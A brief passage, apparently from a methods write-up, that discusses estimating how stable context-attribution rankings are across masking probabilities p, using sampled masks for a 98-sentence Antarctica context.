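For 100 questions, this would take 6,400 short runs per model, and the analyst could count how often the top document changed between p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The 98-sentence Antarctica context has too many subsets to run them all, so it would need separate random samples at each p, with enough masks that chance correlations don't look like real changes. If the top passages rarely changed, the method that takes the least compute would usually be good enough. If they often changed, the analyst would have to decide what the scores should measure before choosing p.
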